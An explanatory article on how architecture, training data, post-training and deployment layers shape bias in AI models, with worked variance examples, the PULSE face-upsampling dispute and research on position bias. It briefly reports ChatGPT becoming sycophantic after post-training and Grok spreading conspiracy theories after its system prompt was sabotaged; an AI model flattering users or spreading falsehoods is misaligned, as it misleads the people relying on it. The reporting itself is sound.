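# Nature and nurture in AI behaviour: what architecture and training data contribute to bias

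## What counts as nature and what counts as nurture in an AI model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Most of the program consists of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the predictions become good. When a model stereotypes a group of people or leans to one political side, the cause may be how its developers designed the network, what they trained it on, or what they put around it afterwards.

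Linguists were early to borrow the terms "nature" and "nurture" for this division. According to *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021), researchers who test neural networks' grasp of grammar invariably frame their results as nature-or-nurture arguments that treat the network as a blank slate. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, starts with no knowledge of language but is not quite a blank slate. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) says it has general preferences that explain much of its success, and adds that networks of different designs can learn different things from the same data.

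### From random weights to a product

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is a convenient model to follow because its developers released the data, code and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for every stage. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The architecture, meaning the fixed design of the network, is a transformer of 32 or 64 layers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The layers combine information from different tokens through a mechanism called attention, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The design lets each token receive information only from the text before it, and in three of every four layers only from a window of 4,096 tokens. The developers added that window partly to make the model cheaper to run.

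Before training, a model's weights are random. Olmo 3 largely follows the recipe of its predecessor, OLMo 2, which draws every weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02 (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). A random seed fixes this draw, called the initialisation, and often the order of the training data. A model in this state produces gibberish, but the way its weights are drawn still affects training. An older scheme, which gave later layers smaller values, made training unstable. In a test designed to provoke instability, replacing it cut the "spike score", a measure of that instability, from 0.40 to 0.03.

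Training then needs an objective, a definition of error. An explainer from CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates it with the words "to be or not to". If the model confidently predicts "the", the error (called the loss) is high, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that "be" becomes more likely next time. For a text of tokens s₁ to sₙ, the loss is

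−[log p(s₁) + log p(s₂ | s₁) + … + log p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)],

which approaches zero as the model assigns each actual token a probability close to 1.

Pretraining applies this objective to a huge body of text. Olmo 3's developers assembled 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.9% from program code. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 0.04%. This data differs greatly from the internet as a whole. The developers started with 252.6 billion web documents and filtered out material such as spam, adult sites and pages without English text, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates reduced that to 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored those pages for quality. Its examples of good text included explanations from a Reddit question forum and logs of real chatbot conversations, so similar pages tended to score well. The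 developers repeated the best pages up to seven times. These choices about what to collect, filter, weight or add are called curation.

The result is a base model, which can continue a text but is poor at refusing harmful requests. It has already seen more than raw web pages. In a shorter "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, the developers mixed in sample instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for later training.

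Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. For Olmo 3, this takes three steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers. Preference training takes pairs of answers to the same request and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The reward can come indirectly from people. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) explains that in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on human preferences between answers assigns the score. The reward can also come from a fixed rule that compares the answer with a reference solution, which works better for mathematics than for qualities such as politeness.

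All this took about 9 of the 56 days that the developers spent training the first 32-billion-weight version, yet a short stage can change a model's behaviour considerably. The Instruct version gives brief answers because its developers designed the preference data to encourage them. CSET also reports that post-training changes in April 2025 made ChatGPT so sycophantic, or prone to flattering agreement, that its developer had to restore an earlier version. In April 2026, it adds, two post-training processes combined to fill GPT models' answers with references to goblins.

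A company that offers the finished model to the public adds further layers. A system prompt, which the user usually does not see, gives instructions before the user's message. Software picks each token from the model's probabilities, often by drawing among the likely ones, because always taking the most likely one makes long answers repetitive. Web search and other tools supply text or calculations that the weights do not contain. Olmo 3 Instruct learned how to call tools from training examples, but it receives the tools' results only when it is in use. Filters may block or rewrite an answer. CSET reports that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, refused to criticise China's ruling party when people used the company's own service, but not when they downloaded the weights and ran them independently. On that account, the refusals came from software around the model, not from its architecture or training.

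| Item | Where it comes from | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Built in | Which tokens can influence which |
| Initialisation | Built in, at random | Where training starts |
| Training objective | Built in, but acts only through data | What counts as an error |
| Pretraining and midtraining text | Learned from data | Language, facts, associations |
| Example answers, preferences, rewards | Learned from data and scores | Manner, refusals, problem-solving |
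| System prompt | Added at use | Instructions for one product |
| Search results and other tool output | Added at use | Information outside the weights |
| Token selection and filters | Added at use | Which text reaches the user |

### Where the analogy breaks down

An AI developer designs both a model's architecture and its training data, and may fit one to the other, whereas nobody designs both a child's genes and its upbringing. To choose their pretraining mix, for example, Olmo 3's developers trained many miniature networks of the same architecture, each with 30 million weights and a different mix, and calculated from the results which mix would do best on their tests. In the resulting mix, science, mathematics and software made up a far larger share of the web text than they do of the web itself.

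Developers can choose values as well. Apertus is a family of open models from Swiss public institutions with a published charter of principles. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a training stage that aligns the 8-billion-weight model with that charter. The 70-billion-weight model did not go through this stage. Apertus 1.5 also fits the analogy poorly because its training started from Apertus 1.0, which had already learned from 15 trillion tokens, rather than from random weights. Whatever the new model was "born" with was therefore itself the product of training. The same is true of any downloaded model that someone fine-tunes.

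The training objective is even harder to classify as nature or nurture. Developers choose it in advance, like the architecture, but it has no effect without data. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, isolated its effect by training small transformers to turn statements into questions, so that "My walrus does move" becomes "Does my walrus move?" Every question in the training set could be formed either by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or by moving the main clause's auxiliary there. The two rules give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", where the first-auxiliary rule produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" The training set contained no questions formed from sentences like this.

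Networks trained to predict every token, in the statement as well as the question, picked the right auxiliary about 76% of the time on average. When the researchers counted only errors in the question during training, keeping the sentences and the general type of network the same, the best setting they tried reached 60%. So the objective can change which rule a network learns from identical examples. However, the narrower objective did as well on two of the other tasks, and results varied with the random seed. The networks were also small, with 12 to 25 million weights in their default sizes, compared with 7 billion in the smaller Olmo 3.

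A system prompt is more like an instruction to an employee than an upbringing. It doesn't change the model's weights, and its direct effect ends when the operator deletes it. That effect can still be drastic. According to CSET, sabotage of the system prompt led xAI's chatbot Grok to spread conspiracy theories about South Africa. Developers can fix a fault in the prompt by editing it, but they may have to retrain the model to fix a fault in its weights.

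### Four meanings of "bias"

Inductive bias is a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others when the data fit both. The walrus networks' tendency towards the main-clause rule is an example. A learner needs some such preference, because past examples alone give no ground for choosing one answer to a new case over another. More data can override the preference or make it irrelevant. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fitted only the main-clause rule, the network generalised perfectly after a few thousand training steps. Inductive bias does harm when it favours the wrong pattern. CSET mentions a medical model that learned to predict disease from hospital-specific marks on chest X-rays instead of from the patient's anatomy, although the images contained both patterns.

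Social bias is a systematic tendency to treat or describe groups of people differently. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) cites a narrower definition, used by some researchers, that ties the difference to historical and structural inequalities of power. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that rates "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" as more probable than the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". A difference in probability is harmless by itself, but the same association does harm when it influences a job reference or a loan decision, or when a chatbot repeats it to many readers.

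A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from consistent judgement, such as favouring one answer regardless of the question. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". This is a nuisance in casual chat, but it is worse when software acts on the answers, for instance when it sorts legal documents by asking a model yes-or-no questions. Recalibrating the answers can often remove the bias, though.

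Political leaning is a consistent tendency to support one side of contested political questions. A model that endorses most arguments for higher taxes and public spending, and rejects most arguments against them, leans left on economics. Whether that is harmful depends on the setting, and people disagree about it. A party's campaign chatbot is supposed to lean, but if a company sells a product as neutral and it leans, users may have no way of noticing.

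### How researchers score bias

In the first method, researchers compute the probability a model gives to a stereotyped sentence and to its counterpart, and count how often the stereotyped sentence is more probable. In the study by Yahia and colleagues, a score above 0.5 means that the model favours stereotypes. The method works even on early checkpoints, which often cannot produce a valid answer to a multiple-choice question. However, these probabilities may be a poor guide to what a model does in use. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* also cites earlier work which found that many of the standard sentence pairs are unclear or make no sense.

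In a forced choice, the model must pick between groups or statements although nothing in the question justifies either answer. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which a school needs a mathematics teacher. The model can be asked to choose between Mary and James, or asked only whether the school should hire Mary. Ten models took a gender test built from stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, scored from 0 for no preference to 1 for a complete preference. They scored between 0.02 and 0.16 when they judged the sentences singly, and between 0.51 and 0.82 when they had to choose. The gap disappeared when the question contained enough information to settle the answer. Not every preference went against the historically disadvantaged group, since the models favoured women in scenarios where being selected was an advantage.

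To judge free text, researchers let the model write and have people, a classifier or another model rate the result. One such measure in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) is the chance that at least one of several answers scores 0.5 or more for toxicity. Although the rating depends on the judge, *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers generally trust generated text most because it is what users see.

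These methods can disagree, even about a single response. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose an answer and explain it. In 34.2% of usable responses, either the choice or the explanation counted as biased, but not both. Wording also affects the choices. Across five equivalent phrasings, 17.1% of the models' choices changed at least once, though some of that variation is random. In a matched comparison, choices changed in 10.5% of cases across three different phrasings, and in 6.3% when the models were asked the identical question three times.

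## Can behaviour be divided into an architecture share and a data share?

Behaviour generally cannot be divided into an architecture share and a data share. Researchers can measure how a model's behaviour changes when they change its architecture or its training data, but the size of each effect usually depends on the other factor. A claim such as "the stereotyping is 70% data" therefore has no fixed meaning, even when the arithmetic behind it is correct.

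### Data need a learner

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a program without any inductive bias cannot generalise. For example, suppose a program must label objects "yes" or "no" based on three yes-or-no features, which make eight possible objects. After it trains on five of them, three are left. There are 2³ = 8 ways to label those three, and all eight fit the training examples. For any new object, four of the labellings give "yes" and four give "no". If every labelling is equally likely to be the true one, any program will get 1.5 of the three right on average, the same as flipping a coin. In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved general versions of this result, called the "no-free-lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats any other on new cases when averaged over all possible patterns.

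Real data contain some patterns far more often than others, so methods whose inductive bias suits those patterns work much better in practice. If most nurses in a corpus are women, most oil-rig workers are men, and no nurse on an oil rig is ever mentioned, the text alone doesn't settle which pronoun a model will prefer for such a nurse. An untrained network has no associations with nurses, so any answer the trained model gives depends on both the text and the model's inductive bias.

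### Why a percentage misleads

The geneticist Richard Lewontin, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), compared two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Genes and environment combine in the second way, and so do architecture and data.

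Geneticists had tried to get round this by studying differences. Instead of asking how much of one person's height comes from genes, they asked how much of the variation in height across a population goes with variation in genes. The method is the analysis of variance, and its basic equation is

Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e.

For AI, Y is one model's score and m is the average over all models. G is the average for models with the same architecture, and E is the average for models with the same training data. GE is the interaction, which is what is left after adding the two separate effects, and e is random error. Lewontin objected that the result describes only the mix of genes and environments in the sample.

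Invented stereotype scores make the objection concrete. Higher scores mean more stereotyping.

| | Corpus 1 | Corpus 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 52 | 60 | 56 |
| Architecture B | 52 | 76 | 64 |
| Average | 52 | 68 | 60 |

Architecture makes no difference on corpus 1 and a difference of 16 points on corpus 2. An analysis of variance over these four models attributes 17% of the variation to architecture, 67% to the corpus and 17% to the interaction between them. If developers had trained nine in ten models on corpus 1, architecture's share would drop to about 2%, even with the same scores in the table. In a sample of models trained only on corpus 2, its share would be 100%.

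The effect of the data also varies. Moving from corpus 1 to corpus 2 adds 8 points for A and 24 for B. We also cannot divide one model's score between architecture and data, because the split depends on which we change first. B on corpus 2 scores 24 points more than A on corpus 1. If we change the corpus first, the data account for 8 of those points and the architecture for 16. If we change the architecture first, the data account for all 24. Averaging the two orders would give the architecture 8 points, but only by convention.

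Architecture's share also doesn't measure how much variation would disappear if everyone used the same architecture. In the example, if everyone switched to B, the variance would rise from 96 to 144, because B is more sensitive to its data. Lewontin criticised the psychologist Arthur Jensen for reading heritability as that kind of measure.

A large architecture share doesn't make a trait permanent either. Lewontin pointed out that a trait with a heritability of 100% can still change completely when the environment does, which is why doctors can treat inherited metabolic disorders. Likewise, even if architecture explained all the variation in some bias among today's models, new training data might still remove that bias.

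The exception is when architecture and data do not interact. If B had scored 56 and 64, it would be 4 points above A on both corpora, and "B adds 4 points" would be a useful general statement. Lewontin accepted this but warned against assuming it just because a sample shows little interaction. Someone who compared A and B only on corpora resembling corpus 1 would see no interaction and would be wrong about corpus 2.

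Later writers have mostly refined the argument. The philosopher Robert Northcott extended it to conclude that the analysis of variance is a poor measure of causal strength in general. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objected that Lewontin's own examples blur the distinction between effects and measurable factors, which makes it look too easy to get from a difference between places to the condition that produced it. The same criticism applies to the table above, which shows that something in corpus 2 raises the score but doesn't identify it.

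### What experiments can ask instead

Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the "norm of reaction", a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. Nobody can complete this table for complex human traits, because researchers cannot observe the same genotype in many different environments. AI researchers can train the same architecture on different corpora, though they can rarely afford many training runs for large language models.

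The useful question is then what changes when we alter one factor and hold the rest fixed. Researchers test this in several ways, but each leaves some possible causes confounded, meaning that they still vary together.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, different architectures | Whether design matters for that data | Size and training settings: one learning rate may suit one network better |
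| Same architecture, different data | Whether data matter for that design | Topic, style, quality and often quantity of text, which change together |
| Same everything, different random seeds | How much scores vary by chance | Starting weights and data order, if one seed sets both |
| Swapped fine-tuning data between two base models | Whether a behaviour follows the base model or the later training | Architecture and pretraining text, which both belong to the base model |
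| Base model against its chat version | What post-training changed overall | Example answers, preferences and rewards; also the chat format |

The comparison between seeds is a check on the other comparisons because it shows how much results vary by chance. If two architectures differ by 3 points, and the same architecture differs by 5 points between seeds, the 3-point difference is very weak evidence that the architecture affects the result.

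Comparing released models gives much weaker evidence than any of these designs, because developers don't pair architectures with data at random. Lewontin described a similar problem in genetics. Genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and discrimination lowers income, so "economic success" would appear heritable in an analysis of variance. In AI, a company that builds small networks for phones might also choose simpler text to train them on. In a survey of released models, an effect of the text could then look like an effect of the architecture.

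### The dispute over a face-upsampling system

AI researchers argued publicly about this question in June 2020, after a program called PULSE produced a white man's face from a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama. PULSE, developed at Duke University, turns heavily pixelated faces into sharp ones. It cannot recover the original face, because the pixels no longer contain it. As Menon, Damian and colleagues explain in *PULSE* (2020), it instead searches the faces that another program, StyleGAN, can generate until it finds one that shrinks to nearly the same pixels. Nvidia had trained StyleGAN on 70,000 photographs from Flickr.

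Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed a system's bias on the photographs used to train it. "ML systems are biased when data is biased," he wrote in a tweet reproduced by The Gradient, an online AI magazine. He added that if someone trained exactly the same system on pictures from Senegal, everyone would look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's work on AI ethics, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias."

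LeCun soon clarified that he thought bias had causes other than data, including the design of features, the architecture, the objective and the way people deploy a system. But he argued that older systems used features that engineers designed by hand, whereas modern networks learn from raw inputs. In his view, choosing one standard type of network over another would not in itself favour people of a particular race, so data remained the main source of bias.

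Good evidence supports this view of PULSE. Menon and colleagues changed the region that the program searched and restarted the search from many random points, and neither change seemed to matter. They concluded that the problem lay mostly in StyleGAN, citing a study in which 72.6% of the faces StyleGAN generated were white and 10.1% were Black. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022), Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues ran something close to LeCun's Senegal experiment. They trained a newer StyleGAN on three sets of 12,000 faces, of which 20%, 50% or 80% were Black and the rest white. Each time, the racial mix of the generated faces matched that of the training set within the margin of error.

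Gebru's objection, though, was about harms, and skewed output is only one of the harms a system can do. In a conference tutorial that same month, quoted by VentureBeat, she said that fairness concerns society as well as datasets and mathematics. A balanced set of photographs would not stop a police force from treating an invented face as a likeness of a suspect. The Flickr photographs also don't explain why the developers missed the problem. Menon told The Register, for *Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases* (2020), that about 90% of the celebrity photographs they had tested PULSE on showed white people. *Beyond Fairness in Computer Vision* (Gebru and Denton, 2024) argues more fully that many harms have no purely technical remedy and that researchers should keep the option of not building a system at all.

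So LeCun could be right about why Obama came out white, and Gebru could also be right that better data would not make such systems harmless. But they did not reach that conclusion in their exchange. LeCun called for a "non-emotional" discussion, many researchers accused him of condescending to a Black woman in her own field, and Gebru withdrew.

In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) challenged LeCun by keeping the data the same and changing the algorithm. They trained a generator on 20% cats and 80% dogs, then shrank test photographs of 125 cats and 500 dogs to 8 by 8 pixels. They restored the photographs with PULSE and with posterior sampling, which picks at random among the possible originals according to how probable each one is. PULSE turned 101 cats into dogs and 10 dogs into cats, while posterior sampling got 70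 cats and 59 dogs wrong. Changing the algorithm but not the generator therefore lowered the error rate for cats from 81% to 56%.

Jalal and colleagues explain the difference with a short calculation. Suppose that 80% of the animals are dogs, and that a blurred picture is twice as likely to arise from a cat as from a dog. The probability that it shows a dog is still

0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3.

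A method that always returns the most likely animal will return a dog every time, even for pictures that look more like cats, while posterior sampling will return a cat a third of the time.

The data still determined which animal PULSE got wrong more often. When the researchers trained the generator on 80% cats instead, PULSE got 123 of 125 dogs wrong and one of 500 cats. Data and algorithm therefore interacted, as in the invented table. Posterior sampling isn't fair by every standard, because equal numbers of mistakes still mean a much higher error rate for the smaller group. The experiment also doesn't show how much PULSE's search contributed to the Obama picture, because the researchers gave each method a different generator for human faces and so could not separate the effect of the search from that of the generator.

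Maluleke and colleagues found another such interaction. Developers often use a setting called truncation, which makes generated faces look better by keeping them closer to the average. Without any retraining, strong truncation cut the proportion of Black faces from 4% to zero in a generator trained on the Flickr photographs, but raised it in the one trained on a dataset in which 80% of the faces were Black.

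Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, turned objections of this kind into a general argument in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021). Hooker observes that everyone in machine learning accepts that design choices affect accuracy, so it would be odd if they had no effect on bias. Standard objectives reward accuracy over the whole dataset, so a network can do well while failing on groups that appear only rarely. Some techniques make those failures worse. Compressing a network to save memory tends to lower accuracy on rare groups while preserving it on common ones. Differential privacy, which protects people in the training data by limiting each example's influence and adding noise, tends to have the same effect. In work that Hooker cites, it reduced accuracy most for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. Stopping training early can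 also matter, because networks tend to learn unusual examples late.

Hooker also objected to LeCun's preferred remedy of showing the network each category equally often during training. Developers would have to know in advance which groups matter and label everyone in the dataset, and the network may still infer group membership from other clues. Changing the design can take less work. For example, developers can compare a network's answers before and after compression and have people inspect the cases that changed, without labelling any groups. Hooker worried that calling bias a data problem lets the people who design and train models treat it as somebody else's job.

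Hooker makes a strong case against ignoring design, but most of the examples concern compression and training settings rather than architecture in the strict sense. They also start from data in which some group is already rare, so they show only that design can enlarge an existing imbalance.

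## Which biases come from the architecture itself?

The clearest bias that architecture causes on its own is toward certain positions in the text. A transformer with random weights already gives the first and last tokens of a passage more influence on its output than the ones in between. A language model can only get stereotypes, by contrast, from data, although its design may make them stronger or weaker.

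### Why the first token gets extra influence

Each layer of a transformer represents every token as a list of numbers. Attention updates this list by taking a weighted average over the tokens, with larger weights for those that seem relevant. The causal mask sets the weight of every later token to zero, because otherwise a model learning to predict the next token could copy the answer from its input. As a side effect, every token's average includes the first token, whose own average includes no other token.

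Suppose a text has three tokens and the network has learned nothing, so each token attends equally to itself and its predecessors. After one layer, the third token draws 1/3 of its information from each of the three. The second token is now half first token and half itself, and the first is unchanged. In the second layer, the third token averages these three mixtures, so the first token's share is

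(1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 11/18,

or 61%. The first token gains because all three mixtures contain some of it. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives a general formula for such networks. For three tokens and H layers, it gives the first token a share of 1 − 2/2ᴴ + 1/3ᴴ, which is 79% after three layers and 99.8% after ten.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved a broader result by treating the mask as a graph, with an arrow from one token to another if the second can attend to the first. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share of every token's context approaches 100%, whatever the text is about. The proof assumes limits on the size of the model's weights and relies on the fact that attention never gives an allowed token a weight of exactly zero. A sliding window, like the one in most layers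 of Olmo 3, only slows the growth of the first token's share. In designs where the first several tokens can all attend to one another, their combined share approaches 100% instead.

Actual language models do not lose the rest of the text like this, because two other parts of the design help prevent it. One is the residual connection, which adds each token's previous list of numbers to the result of attention, so each token keeps much of its own information. If a token keeps half of its own information and takes the other half from attention, the last token's own share after two layers is 44% instead of 11%, and the middle token has the least influence.

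| Where the third token's information comes from | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Three layers, attention only | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| Two layers, half attention and half residual | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The other part is the positional encoding, which supplies information about where tokens are. ALiBi, one version, subtracts a fixed penalty m from a token's attention score for each step of distance. Rotary encoding, or RoPE, rotates each token's lists of numbers by an angle that depends on its position, and tends to favour nearby tokens less strongly. Wu and colleagues calculate that with a fixed penalty, influence peaks about t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens back, where t is the number of layers. With m = 0.5, that is about 15 tokens back for 10 layers and 31 for 20 layers. Adding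 layers therefore moves the peak towards the start of the text, and increasing the penalty moves it towards the end.

### Position bias in real models

When people ask a model about a long document, the answer can depend on where the relevant passage appears. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models including GPT-3.5 and Claude answered questions best when that passage came near the beginning or end of the prompt. This weakness became known as "lost in the middle", and it is much more severe in some models than in others. Many researchers attributed it to habits learned in training or to positional encodings.

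Chowdhury looked for the pattern in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model by measuring how much a small change to each of 2,048 tokens would alter the final result. The first tokens and the very last one had far more effect than those in the middle, with or without rotary encoding. Rotary encoding cannot favour any distance before training, because random directions are just as random after a rotation. The most influential positions had about 100 times the effect of the least influential before training, and about 1,000 times afterwards. Training added local peaks, such as at boundaries between documents, but the dip in the middle remained.

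*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) studies ten trained models with 3 billion to 176 billion weights. It predicts the influence of each position from the mask, the positional encoding and the strength of the residual connections. For models with ALiBi, its attention calculation leaves out the content of the text. The average mismatch between prediction and measurement was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.62 for a calculation that ignored residual connections. Chowdhury objects that the strength of the residual connections came from trained models, so the prediction does not fully separate architecture from learning.

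A third study, *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026), examined four trained models layer by layer, the largest of them Llama-3-8B. The researchers moved a ten-word window along each text one word at a time, so that every word they counted appeared at every position in the window. They estimated how much each position contributed to the next-word prediction. The pattern across positions was almost identical in eight ordinary texts and in one with scrambled words, with correlations above 0.99. The last two positions accounted for roughly 30–40% of the total contribution in early layers, and the last word accounted for nearly all of it in the final layer. The models also had a slight preference for the first positions, which faded in deeper layers.

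This result is compatible with the proof that depth favours the first token, because the two studies measure different things. Wu and colleagues track information from each original token, wherever in the network it has moved, while Rahimi and colleagues measure the position where information sits in a given layer. A transformer predicts the next token from the last position, so any information it uses must have reached that position by the final layer, including information from the first token.

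The scrambling test shows that the pattern hardly depends on the text a model is processing. But all four models had already been trained, so the pattern could have come from their training text. Chowdhury's random networks are better evidence that it starts with the architecture. Word type still made some difference in the scrambling study. Words such as "the" and "of" mattered more when they were recent, while nouns and verbs kept more influence from early positions.

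Training data can also change which positions a network favours. Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find a matching item among eight and give its label. Even when the match was equally likely to be in any position, the networks did better when it came early, and this preference grew with depth. Performance dipped in the middle only when the match had always been first or last in the training examples. A network with a causal mask and no positional encoding learned only the preference for the beginning from those examples, so the architecture also limited which biases it could learn from the data.

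Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, found a similar result with memory tasks. Networks trained to recall the most recent items favoured the end of a list, and those trained to recall both the most recent items and whole lists did worst on items in the middle. The mask and residual connections therefore give positions in a transformer's input uneven influence before training, and the training tasks help determine how poorly it uses the middle. Neither Chowdhury nor Herasimchyk and colleagues claim to have shown that this uneven influence causes models to miss facts in long documents.

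### Which rule a network learns

Architecture can also give a network an inductive bias towards one grammatical rule over another. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) showed this in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, using the question-forming task that Ahuja and colleagues later used with transformers. Here too, the training questions fitted both the first-auxiliary rule and the main-clause rule. The study used recurrent networks, a design common before transformers that processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary.

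The researchers compared three recurrent units, which are formulas for updating that summary. They tested each unit without attention, with attention based only on location, and with attention based on content, and trained 100 networks for each combination. The table gives the median share of new sentences for which a network chose the main clause's auxiliary.

| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
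|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | Failed the basic task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Switching from location-based to content-based attention made the simple recurrent network more likely to follow the main-clause rule and the GRU much less likely. This is another interaction, here between two parts of the architecture, the attention mechanism and the recurrent unit. Networks of identical design also differed widely from one random seed to another.

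McCoy and colleagues traced part of the gap between GRUs and LSTMs to a small technical detail that has no obvious connection with English grammar. A GRU keeps the numbers in its summary between −1 and 1, whereas an LSTM has a set of numbers without limits. Unlimited numbers make it easier to count words, and counting may help a network learn a rule about which auxiliary comes first. Under location-based attention, adding a limit to the LSTM raised its score for the main-clause rule from 5% to 43%, while removing the GRU's limit lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

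The researchers gave the networks a second task, changing the tense of a sentence. Only networks given the correct grammatical tree of each sentence preferred the tree-based rule on both tasks. McCoy and colleagues suggested that human-like grammar might require such structure in the architecture, at least for a learner that has only text.

Later work with transformers weakened that suggestion. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes transformers that were trained on large amounts of natural text, such as Wikipedia, before being trained on the ambiguous questions. They then followed the tree-based rule, although their design included no tree structure. Ahuja and colleagues found that even the small training set helped more than it seemed to. Besides questions, it included statements for the network to copy, and some of these had the sentence structure missing from the questions. Without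 the copying examples, transformers followed the main-clause rule far less often, although their results on the tense task hardly changed. An apparently built-in preference can therefore come partly from examples that researchers thought were neutral.

### What architecture does to stereotypes

In an untrained language model, "he" and "she" are lists of random numbers. If someone swapped the two words throughout the training text, a model that would have linked nurses with women would link them with men instead, even with the same architecture. The architecture can affect how strong the link becomes, but the training text determines which gender nurses are linked with.

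Some of the strongest evidence that a network's design affects social bias comes from face recognition. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) trained 29 existing architectures in 355 runs on two collections of photographs, each with equal numbers of men and women. For each test photograph, they counted how many pictures of other people the network placed closer to it than the nearest picture of the same person, then measured the gap between the average counts for men and women. Among reasonably accurate networks, overall error was only weakly correlated with this gap (0.11 in one collection and 0.29 in the other), so choosing the most accurate network would not reliably give the fairest one.

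The researchers then ran an automatic search through 729 variants of one architecture for networks that were both accurate and fair. On the larger collection, the search found a network with an error of 3.66% and a gap of 0.23, compared with 3.56% and 0.27 for the standard version. On the smaller collection, the best new network had a gap of 1.96, against 4.60 for an established system called ArcFace. The advantage also held for race and age, which the search had not taken into account. One clue to the cause is that a separate classifier could recover a person's gender from the final layer of one new network only 70% of the time, compared with at least 86% for the standard networks.

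Dooley and colleagues go too far in concluding that biases are inherent in architectures. Their search also varied the loss function, the training algorithm and the learning rate, so some of the improvement may have come from those. They cite earlier work in which untrained face-recognition networks showed the same biases as trained ones, which rules out training data as the only cause. But the bias in an untrained network may still depend partly on the test photographs. If pictures of one group look more alike, in lighting or hairstyle for example, random weights may separate them less well.

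For years, there was little evidence about how architecture affects bias in language models. The survey *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021) found only a few relevant studies. One reported more gender bias in larger versions of GPT-2. Another found that translation systems with separate components for each language were less biased than systems with shared components, because the separate components encoded more information about gender.

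Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025) later trained 243 small models to compare architectures directly in *From n-gram to Attention*. Eighty-one were n-gram models, which predict a word by counting what followed the preceding few words in the training text. The other 162 were transformers with two to six layers and four to 16 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism). The training text was Wikipedia from 2018, 2020 or 2024. The researchers added up to 1,000 stereotyped sentences generated by GPT-4o to some copies of this text, at most 0.07% of the data. They compared the probabilities each model gave to 1,508 pairs of stereotyped and less stereotyped sentences, with 0.5 as the neutral score.

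The number of layers and heads had no significant relationship with the transformers' scores. The effect of the added sentences depended on the type of model. On the 2018 Wikipedia, adding all 1,000 sentences raised the average for transformers with standard attention from 0.34 to 0.48, but the average for n-gram models only from 0.41 to 0.42. The transformer architecture amplified a pattern in the data in this sense, because the same few sentences influenced these transformers far more than the n-gram models. The result did not extend to somewhat larger transformers based on GPT-2, whose average fell from 0.51 to 0.49 with the added sentences.

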